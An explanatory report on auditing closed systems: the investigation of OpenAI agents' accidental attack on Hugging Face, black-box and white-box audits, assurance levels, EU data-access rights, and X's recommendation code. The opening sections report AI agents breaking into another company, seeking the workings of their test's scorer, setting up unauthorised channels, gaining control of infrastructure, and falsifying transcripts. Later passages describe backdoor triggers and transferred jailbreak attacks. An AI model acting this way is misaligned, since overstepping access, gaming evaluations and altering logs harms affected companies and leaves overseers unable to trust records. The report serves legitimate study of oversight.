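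The records were worse at showing who was responsible. On July 16, Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Each company held part of the evidence, and nobody had combined it.

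The agents' actions also left their motive unclear. Hugging Face concluded from the actions that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the agents' written reasoning. It found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed mainly to want to know how the test's automatic scorer worked. A log of tool calls alone would not have revealed this difference.

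Three researchers worked on the METR investigation at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run. To see how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that created each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A check like this requires two separate records of the same events.

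The records still had several gaps. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some seemed to stop early. Individual actions had no timestamps, so METR estimated when they happened and tested its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The agents had also communicated through other channels that the copy of the message board did not include, a real example of the uninstrumented path problem.

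METR also estimates that agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it acknowledges that a sufficiently successful falsification might leave no trace. A hash chain would have preserved entries that were false from the start, but it could have helped reveal later changes. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained enough control of its infrastructure that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board but couldn't rule it out. If the board had been kept in a hash chain, a witness holding fingerprints from July 13 could have settled the question.

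Even complete records would have been hard to read, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and METR could not rule out that they had sometimes misled it. The researchers spot-checked what they could. Their broad findings, such as the existence of the message board, have plenty of direct evidence, but individual anecdotes summarised by an AI analyst are less reliable.

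The public can check much less than METR could. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, added up the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline and got 17,613, which matches the rounded figure but doesn't confirm the entries behind those totals. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report and limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, but readers can't check this.

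### What an operator could publish

There are good reasons not to publish such logs in full. Hugging Face's logs contained credentials, which is partly why the company analysed them on its own computers. The benefits agency's log would show who claims benefits and perhaps why. Nian and colleagues note that detailed records can conflict with the data-minimisation principle in European privacy law, but do not resolve the conflict.

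Redaction helps protect personal data but is unreliable. halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary of each tool call's inputs instead of the originals. It finds personal data by looking for common patterns, which works for an email address but could easily miss a sentence about someone's illness. Hashing also protects short values poorly. There are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, so a computer can hash them all and see which one matches, unless the recorder mixes in a secret value. Removing more fields protects people better, but it may remove a field an auditor needs to decide whether the agency followed a rule.

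Every operator of a high-stakes system could publish only the count and the last fingerprint each day, which would reveal almost no private information. The public couldn't use them to learn what happened, but publishing them would make it much harder for the operator to change its account later.

The claimant could also receive her own entries. With a simple chain like halo-record's, she would need the contents of every later entry to connect hers to the published fingerprint, and those entries concern other people. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one is left. To check one entry in a log of 16,000, she would need only 14 other fingerprints and nobody else's data. One proposal posted with the IETF uses such a tree for agents' records and has an independent witness countersign the final fingerprint.

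Her own entries can show that the agency used a threshold of 0.70 in her case, but not how many other eligible people lost their payments. The agency could publish totals, and a zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that those totals follow from the log without revealing the entries. Finding out who was really eligible would still require checking people's files.

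## The case for access that the public does not have

No public tool can open the benefits agency's files on its claimants. Critics of public auditing argue more broadly that even when outsiders can test a system freely, their tests will miss failures that someone with inside access could find.

### What inside access adds

Casper and colleagues made this argument in 2024, when all publicly known external audits of the leading models had been black-box, with at most a little documentation. Their main objection to black-box audits is that a model has too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Guessing works badly against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model during training. Suppose the agency's model gave a low score to any file containing a certain odd phrase. A fraudster who knew the phrase could include it to avoid suspension,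 and an auditor could test thousands of ordinary files without discovering the backdoor.

White-box access helps an auditor search for failures more effectively. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the output most strongly towards a failure, make those changes and repeat. The search may end in a string of gibberish that defeats the model's safeguards and that nobody would have thought to try. The public already gets some of this benefit, because an attack developed on an open model can also work on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. But a closed model that resists such an attack may still have weaknesses that the open model lacks.

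An auditor with the weights can also train the model further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge behind a dangerous answer often remains, and training on a small number of new examples can make the model give such answers. Testing the public version doesn't show what someone could do with stolen weights.

Studying a model's internal values can sometimes support a stronger conclusion than studying its replies. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only the replies can compare how the model answers self-described conservatives and self-described liberals. With access to the model's internal values, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do it, the model probably isn't adjusting its replies to the user's politics.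 But a capable model is likely to keep track of what a user has just told it, so this test would rarely clear a model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

Outside-the-box access helps investigators find causes. If the agency's model gave unfairly high scores to people from one district, the training data might show that past investigations had concentrated there. Investigators have had inside access to welfare systems in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, but a claimant or a charity can't count on getting it.

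Developers can also read public tests, so they can correct a model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Later evidence mostly supports the argument. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's account of the agents' motive rested on written reasoning that the public couldn't read in full. But access has improved slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users. A few collaborations with government institutes had tried deeper access, for example to models' reasoning or internal documents.

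The 2024 paper was about how well an auditor can see a system. In the newer paper, Brundage and colleagues, who include Casper, add the danger that an auditor will examine the wrong system. A developer may have versions of a model with fewer safeguards for particular customers, and others that only its staff use. An auditor could have every weight of the best-known model and still miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, and no test of a public product would have covered them.

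### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with access to non-public information check the companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), indicating how far readers can rely on its conclusions.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
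|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; the model's reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | A partial view of the models' internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; wider interviews | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
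| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

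Auditors can draw stronger conclusions when they have more access. At AAL-1, they might report that after three weeks they had found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff had followed the release procedure. They could rule out a large undisclosed training run only at AAL-3 or above.

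Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year and considered AAL-4 not yet feasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

The proposal is closer to the public methods than the critics' argument might suggest. An AAL-1 audit still relies mainly on sending inputs through an API, though auditors can try more versions and settings. At AAL-2, auditors would use statistical signatures to check that the company has deployed the model they examined, much as a customer can test a relay. AAL-4 needs attestation and tamper-evident logs, and the main difference from public methods at that level is who can inspect the information behind the proofs.

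The proposal calls for continuous access because companies keep changing the filters, prompts and tools around a model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as happened with the Claude Code changes. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examining each major release or incident when it occurs, and monitoring settings and API behaviour automatically. A finding would lapse when one of its assumptions stopped being true.

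Auditors can have official status and still lack the records they need. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), outside auditors assess the largest platforms every year (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites an analysis which found that TikTok's auditors couldn't verify whether the company had modified its system during the period under review.

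The proposal wouldn't help the benefits claimant much. It covers companies that develop frontier models and leaves out organisations that only use them, so somebody else would have to audit the agency's threshold.

### Who audits the auditors

An auditor with privileged access usually depends on the company that grants it. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite Enron and Wirecard, whose financial auditors failed to stop their frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI have only a few large potential clients. Some of the paper's co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, which gives them a professional interest in more auditing but doesn't make their argument wrong.

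The proposed remedies include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a public body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. These rules are sensible, but AAL-1 audits, the kind that already exist, would be subject to lighter ones.

Companies also choose which auditors get access. Participation is voluntary, and the contracts are usually confidential. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An auditor who publishes something embarrassing may not be given access again, and one who has signed a nondisclosure agreement may be unable to publish it.

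Even an honest audit of a secret model is hard to check, because only someone with the same access can repeat the work. AAL-4 would require several independent teams for this reason. By contrast, anyone who doubts what Nudo and colleagues found about Community Notes can download the same ratings and try a different comparison.

Casper and colleagues accept that access is necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a poor audit can be worse than none if it leads people to trust an unsafe system. These points are a reason for auditors with privileged access to publish whatever others can check, such as a fingerprint of the model they examined and the tests they ran, but they don't make outside testing better at finding a backdoor.

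### A legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA limits the operator's choice over access. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the list of these services has included ChatGPT as a search engine since August 2026.

Article 40 contains two separate rights of access. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform but that researchers want in bulk, and the platform handles the applications. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, and a regulator decides who gets it.

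On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA). Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists a paid blue checkmark that deceived users and an unreliable archive of advertisements among the breaches. Another breach, which accounted for €40 million of the fine, concerned researchers' access to data. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, stress that this breach involved only public data. X offered researchers access equivalent to what any customer could buy for $5,000 a month.

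For five months after the right took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees assessed them part-time. It also turned away researchers based outside the EU, though the law has no such restriction, and prohibited researchers from scraping (automatically copying public pages).

In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data, without quotas, until the end of June for a study of the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) points out that the ruling lets researchers sue where they are based. The organisation had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to go to court.

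On 15 July, the Commission accepted X's promises of free API access in generous volumes, faster decisions and terms that allow eligible researchers to scrape. Samuel (2026) was cautious about these promises in *X's Data Access Remedies* at the end of that month, partly because X was still challenging the decision in court. He also cites a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms, in which X had not granted any applicant direct access. Researchers with a grievance may be more likely to contribute to it, but X's record gives little reason to assume that the promises will be enough.

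Access to non-public data has been slower still. The right to it took full effect in October 2025, but nobody had obtained approval by mid-September 2026, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, be free of commercial interests and have a plan for protecting the data. They must also show that their project concerns a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to elections, and that they can't get the data elsewhere.

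The regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland, makes the final decision. If it approves an application, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* by the Irish law firm Matheson. The platform can ask for changes, and a mediator may become involved. The regulator can end access later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

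With a successful request, researchers could answer questions that they can't answer with public tools. Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's algorithm changed users' opinions, but they didn't show why, and X's published feed code is incomplete. Researchers have asked for records of the experiments that platforms run on their users. Those records might show what X knew about the effects of its ranking.

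Official data also need checking from outside. Stravato Emes reports studies in which the platforms' research APIs omitted about half of the content users saw in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. Researchers can find such gaps by comparing the official data with donated records of what users received, so donated data remain useful even to someone with a legal right of access.

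### Asking a question without seeing the system

OpenMined develops open-source privacy software that lets outside researchers get answers to specific questions about a closed system without observing it directly or receiving a copy. Casper and colleagues describe one way to arrange this. An auditor gets full access to a mock version of the model and data, uses it to write a test, and submits the test to run on the real model and data.

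Suppose the benefits agency says it suspends only claimants who score 0.80 or higher. An auditor writes a short program that counts suspended claimants with scores below 0.80, and tests it on invented files. The agency checks that the program returns only a number, then runs it on the real files. If the program returns 3,000, the auditor has shown that the agency broke its own rule, without reading anyone's file.

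The auditor still needs a reason to believe that the agency used the real files. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip, can attest to which program ran. It can't detect whether someone altered the files beforehand, but an auditor could detect this by comparing them with a fingerprint that a witness stored earlier.

Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. If 41 people in a town lost their payments, and the count without one named woman is 40, the auditor learns that she lost hers. Someone therefore has to limit the questions or make the answers slightly imprecise. The auditor also has to know what to ask. A person reading the files might notice that the agency had confused two claimants with the same name, which the program above would never reveal.

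Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined has tested its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure enclaves to protect both sides' material. Trials so far have covered only small systems that were not in production. If the method worked at scale, an agency could accept programs from anyone, not just from an auditor it had chosen. Other people could then repeat a finding by submitting the same program, though the agency would still decide which programs to run.

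### Which secrets public tools can keep

Operators have several reasons for secrecy, some better than others. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may restrict access partly because an audit could expose poor performance and lead to legal liability. That is a weak reason to restrict access, because an audit that shielded a company from those outcomes would be useless.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason, since a leak of the weights could destroy much of a model's commercial value and help people misuse it. Public tools can accommodate this fairly well, because black-box tests don't require the weights, and zero-knowledge proofs and attestations can show which model ran without revealing them. But the public can't search a model's internals for backdoors without the weights. For that, Casper and colleagues recommend letting auditors work on the developer's premises or through an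 API that runs their analyses without releasing the weights. They argue that this need not be riskier than employing people, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

Privacy is the best reason for the benefits agency to keep its files closed. Publishing totals and log fingerprints instead of the files can address part of this concern, but someone bound by confidentiality still has to read a sample of the files to estimate how many suspensions were wrong. Privacy is a weaker reason for platforms to refuse access to public posts. Bruns notes that companies that called their data too sensitive for researchers also regularly sell it to customers.

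Operators also fear that publishing their rules will help people evade them. If a platform announces that it blocks new accounts after 50 links a day, spammers will stop at 49. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies already withhold details of how their models might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Public tools can only partly accommodate this secrecy. The platform could publish a fingerprint of its rule now and the rule itself after replacing it, so that outsiders could then check the rule against the records. In the meantime, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the platform had applied the same rule to everyone. But until the platform publishes the rule, only an auditor with privileged access can judge whether it is reasonable.

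Some published rules help cheats much more than others. X publishes the formula and threshold for Community Notes, but the Telegram channel that campaigned against a note needed neither. The agency's threshold of 0.80 would be little help to a fraudster who couldn't find out his own score. The agency could therefore publish the threshold and keep the scoring model secret. If it also told the claimant her score of 0.72, she would have grounds for an appeal.

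## Is the published code the code that runs? X's recommendation system

A published threshold would help the benefits claimant only if it were the one in force. Any published program raises the same question of whether it is the one in use. X's "For You" feed is the best case for examining this, because no other large platform has published as much of its recommendation code. Outsiders can't check the feed by rerunning it, as they can with Community Notes, because X builds a new feed each time a user opens the app and publishes neither the input data nor the resulting feeds. They have to rely on the code and what X says about it.

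### Six releases in two repositories

Twitter, as X was then called, published the first version of the code on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk said this would let anyone interested work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The company made substantial updates to this repository in July 2023 and September 2025. In January 2026 it published a rewritten system in a separate repository under the name of xAI, Musk's AI company, and updated it in May and August.

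| Release | Repository | What it contained | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Twitter | Much of the code that finds, ranks and filters posts | Trained models, training data, some safety code |
| July 2023 | Twitter | Revised code, including a boost for authors who could sell subscriptions | Trained models, training data |
| September 2025 | Twitter | A rebuilt feed pipeline that can use labels from X's language model, Grok | Trained models, Grok's prompts, live settings |
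| January 2026 | xAI | A rewritten system with a new ranking model, Phoenix | The trained model, its training data, the ranking weights |
| May 2026 | xAI | A pipeline anyone can run, a small demonstration model, code for classifying posts and placing adverts | The full-size model, the ranking weights |
| August 2026 | xAI | Ranking weights, filters, Phoenix's training code | The full-size trained model, Grok-based systems that predict rule violations |

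Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, note that X's Help Center and transparency pages refer to the older repository, so a reader who follows them may end up studying code from September 2025.

X has also published less often than it promised. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Musk said on 10 January 2026 that X would release "all code" for recommending posts and adverts within seven days, then do so again every four weeks. The code appeared on 20 January. The next update in the repository's notes is dated 15 May, more than 16 weeks later, and another 13 weeks passed before the August release. In 2023 Musk had said that X would change the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, and if it still changes about that often, even an exact copy of the code is out of date within days.

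### Tracing the feed backwards

Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 update. Such audits are rare. In a review they cite of 176 algorithm audits, only one inspected source code, and it did not concern a recommendation system. The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer started from what users see and worked backwards.

They first used X's public statements to list components worth inspecting, such as the Grok integration and the different kinds of verified account. Then they found the code that assembles the finished feed and followed its connections to each component on the list. They checked reachability, meaning whether the feed's program ever calls the component, and set aside any code that nothing calls. For the rest, they traced every input upstream until they found its origin in the repository or reached something X had not published,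 which they call a dead-end.

Finally, they put each component into one of four classes.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula for an account's reputation score |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in force | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
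| III, interface only | A call to an outside service or model, and what it returns | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV, opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

Outsiders can exactly recompute a Class I component such as the reputation score. The score starts from PageRank, a measure of how central an account is in the network of follows. The formula takes the natural logarithm of the PageRank, multiplies it by 5.21, adds 130 and rounds the result, keeping it between 0 and 100. An account with a PageRank of 0.00000001 scores 34, and one with ten times as much scores 46, before a penalty for accounts that follow far more people than follow them. But outsiders can learn almost nothing from the formula about how many people see an account's posts, because the score affects the feed only as one input to a ranking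 model that X has not published.

### One reply on its way to a feed

To show how the classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer traced how the pipeline handles a reply by someone with a paid blue checkmark when the potential viewer doesn't follow that person.

1. A component called tweet-mixer finds the reply. It combines about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run (Class II), and some of them query unpublished indexes (Class III).
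2. Filters check that the reply is less than 48 hours old, isn't a duplicate and hasn't already been on the viewer's screen. X wrote these rules into the code itself (Class I).
3. Outside services supply the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the reply matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels (Class III).
4. Navi, a ranking model on another server, predicts the probability of 15 reactions, such as a like or a reply (Class III). The program multiplies each probability by a ranking weight and adds up the results. The weights come from outside the code (Class II).
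5. The program multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. That leaves 0.5625 of the original score.
6. If X has switched them on, four more filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence (Class II logic that depends on Class III labels).
7. The program places the surviving posts among adverts, account suggestions and other modules, at fixed positions (Class I). One of these modules, a video carousel, relies on a product that is missing from the release (Class IV).

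The figure of 0.5625 comes from two default settings, both of which X can override when the program runs. The reply would keep 81% of its score if both live values were 0.9, and 25% if both were 0.5.

Even the correct factor wouldn't show how much reach the reply loses. The program typically starts with about 1,700 candidate posts, and the reply's reach depends on how its score compares with theirs. Suppose its score falls from 2.0 to 1.125. If no other post scores more than 1, the reply still comes first. If 200 other posts score between 1.125 and 2.0, the viewer will probably never scroll far enough to see it.

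### Thirteen dead-ends

The audit found 13 dead-ends in the code that the feed's program can reach. They can be grouped by what is missing.

| What is missing | Dead-ends | What outsiders can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Models and scores (4) | The Navi ranking model; the alternative Phoenix model; the services that compute interest similarity; the data and job settings behind the reputation score | How a post earns its score |
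| Grok's labels (3) | The prompts and model that produce them; the definitions of the labels; the codes that link scores to topics | What makes a post "spam" or "low quality" |
| Lists and products kept elsewhere (4) | The source of the evergreen table; the process that fills an index of evergreen videos; the source of the Gold, Gray and Legacy verification flags; the product behind the video carousel | How X selects posts and accounts for special treatment |
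| Live settings (2) | The values of the 30 ranking weights; the on/off switches for Grok's labels, Phoenix, the evergreen channels and some logging | Which components run, and which reactions X rewards |

The March 2023 code multiplied a Blue-verified author's score by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for those who didn't. The 2025 code no longer contains this boost, but it passes the author's checkmark status to Navi as an input. Navi might have learned to favour verified authors, penalize them or ignore the information. So an outsider can establish that X removed the explicit boost from the published code, but not whether paying for a checkmark still increases an author's reach. The EU's fine didn't concern ranking, so it isn't evidence either way.

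When Grok's labels are on, the program labels each post's political leaning, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics and it doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input in the release that uses it. But the program can also log how many posts of each leaning it served to a viewer, along with the viewer's user ID. Logging is off by default, and nobody outside X knows whether the company has turned it on or whether an unpublished service reads the logs. The comment may be accurate, but outsiders can check it only against the published code.

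Moderation has also become harder to inspect. In 2023, X used classifiers to make safety decisions, and outsiders could at least see how they were designed. The 2025 code can use labels from Grok instead, but it does not define "slop" or "low quality". Access to the prompts would help, though even someone with both the prompts and the model might not get the same label twice. Grok labels each post once and the system stores the result, so an auditor would need the stored label to reconstruct a decision.

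### Code that no longer runs

A release can also mislead people by including old code. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that the 2025 repository doesn't define, so the references look like dead ends. All 36 settings appear, with names and default values, in the July 2023 version. The references come from three old pipelines that the 2025 update left in place when it rebuilt the feed around a single new one.

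The repository contains a filter against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, but nothing in the published 2025 feed calls it, and X has apparently abandoned it. A journalist who searched the code for "competitor" could easily miss this and report that X suppresses its rivals. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they would have made similar mistakes without the reachability check.

The check is also limited because it follows the connections in the published code, which may differ from those on X's servers. X could be running a pipeline it never published or still using an old one somewhere. The researchers say explicitly that their conclusions are about the released code. They used Claude models to search the repository and trace references, but verified each claim themselves against a fixed, archived version, and other people can repeat those checks.

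### The ranking weights

Reading code can sometimes show that the published settings are not the ones in use. In the 2025 release, all 30 ranking weights default to zero. With those values, every post's weighted sum would be zero and the model's predictions would not affect the order of the feed. X must load other values when the program runs.

The missing values matter because they can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 3%. The table leaves out all other reactions.

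| Weights | Like | Reply | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Twitter's 2023 file | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.425 |
| September 2025 defaults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2026 release | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Post A wins with equal weights, and post B wins with either set of non-zero weights that the company has published.

People still quote the 2023 weights, often incorrectly. The weights come from an explanatory file in a companion repository of machine-learning code. In that file, a like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, while a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75. An ordinary reply was therefore worth 27 likes, as Bekavac and Mayer report. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for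 transparency, researchers say* (2026) both give 27 retweets, twice the correct figure of 13.5.

Some of the weights Twitter first published were reportedly out of date from the start. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that users found weights in the 2023 code under which a like counted more than a retweet. Twitter's engineers then said these dated from the time of Jack Dorsey, a former chief executive, and replaced them on GitHub. This account is secondhand, but if it is right, Twitter had published settings it no longer used, and outsiders could not have discovered this from the code and learned of it only because the company announced it.

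X left the weights out of the January 2026 release, "for security reasons". It published them on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main ones:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending it by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
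| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X published the weights without explaining what they multiply, and some readers concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of real reactions. On average, the predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

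The August files use a factor of 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. The 2025 default was the same, so it was probably realistic. But X also runs experiments in which some settings, such as those for a boost to little-known authors, differ between groups of users, so a user who knows the published values still can't tell which ones applied to her feed.

### A small model that anyone can run

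Engadget's February 2026 article quotes Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms. He wanted to use X's January release in his work but found that "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm". The May release partly met this objection by including a trained demonstration model, in an archive of about 3 GB, and a script that runs the main steps in order. In the accompanying README (the introductory file), X (2026) says the script mirrors how the two stages fit together in production.

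The script first searches for posts the user might like. Phoenix converts the user's history of likes, replies and other reactions into a list of 256 numbers, and each post into a list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A high total suggests a good match. In the ranking stage, a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, takes the user's history and the best matches as input and predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, report or otherwise react to each post. In the full system, a further step combines these predictions using the ranking weights.

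X adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had published earlier. The demonstration version has two layers. A transformer layer of this width normally contains about 800,000 trained numbers, so the two should take up only a few megabytes. Most of the 3 GB is probably tables for looking up users and posts.

Researchers can run this model to answer questions about the design. For example, X says that candidate posts can't influence one another's scores. A researcher could test this by scoring one post by itself and then again alongside 30 others. If the score stays the same, the full-size model should also score posts independently, provided it uses the same code to separate them.

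The demonstration can't show what any real user would see. If it ranked a football post above one about an election, that wouldn't show how X treats politics, because the full-size model has different learned parameters. The researcher would also lack the user's history, the posts available at that moment and their safety labels. The May release didn't include the ranking weights either, although a researcher could now add the ones from August.

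In August, X added the code for training Phoenix, along with invented test data. Outsiders can use these to check how training works, but they can't recreate the live model without the records of what hundreds of millions of people liked and ignored. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on the 2023 release, *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, argues that such data matter more than code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. X couldn't publish its users' records without compromising their privacy.

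Without a record of what was running on which date, outsiders can't tell whether a difference between releases reflects a change in the system or a gap in the publication. The May README lists Phoenix as the source of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In the August code, SimClusters, an older system that groups accounts by shared interests, also supplies such posts. X may have left a live component out of the May release, or it may have brought SimClusters back during the summer. The same uncertainty applies to the age limit on posts, which Engadget reports was one day in the January code and 48 hours in the August code.

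### What X withholds, and why

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the January code was a "redacted" version of the algorithm. He thinks such releases create a pretence of transparency by giving the impression that outsiders could use them for auditing, which he said is "not really possible at all". He also said X is moving more of its decisions into neural networks, which even its own engineers can't fully explain.

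His first criticism goes a little too far. Using an earlier release that was also incomplete, and without X's help, Bekavac and Mayer established that X had removed the explicit boost for paid accounts, that the feed's main ranking pipeline drops posts after 48 hours, and that the program can log the political leaning of what people see. But they agree with him about the limits, concluding that the release shows auditors where to look but not what the recommender does. His point about neural networks has become stronger, since publishing more of the surrounding code doesn't explain the model.

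The August release addressed some of the critics' complaints. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, citing TechCrunch, that it was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. The August release left out the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules. X said that publishing them would help bad actors evade the rules or create spam. According to Social Media Today, Twitter gave a similar reason in 2023, saying it had excluded code that would compromise users' safety and privacy or its own ability to fight manipulation.

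An anonymous website, *What's missing* (2026), lists further omissions, including the trained Phoenix model, the prompts for classifying posts, the advertising auction and some rule files. It also reports that X replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99. The site's anonymity is a reason for some caution, but anyone can compare its list with the repository.

The argument about bad actors is reasonable for spam cutoffs but was less convincing for the ranking weights. X withheld the weights for security in January and published them in August, so it must have decided that the risk was either small or worth taking. The argument also doesn't explain why X withheld even the definitions of labels such as "low quality". As Bekavac and Mayer note, outsiders can't judge from the release whether secrecy about a particular component is justified.

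### What would settle the question

X could easily provide some of the missing evidence. It could publish its live settings each time they change, with dates and the values for each experimental group. This would move many components from Class II to Class I. X could also publish a list of the components that are running and delete or mark the rest, which would have prevented any confusion over the 36 old references.

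Releases would be far more useful if X numbered them to match the version running on the platform. If every feed carried that number, a user who saw something odd could look up the code and settings in use at the time. For Grok's labels, Bekavac and Mayer recommend publishing the prompts and each label's accuracy.

Even with these measures, outsiders would still have to take X's word that the published version is the one in use. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk said on 15 July 2026 that X would publish its entire codebase after a security review and invite outside reviewers to verify that the running system matches it. The August release did not go that far. X let outside researchers read the code before publishing it, but reading code doesn't show what is on the servers. Verifying that the two match would require access to those servers, or an attestation that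 covers the many services involved and the settings they load after starting.

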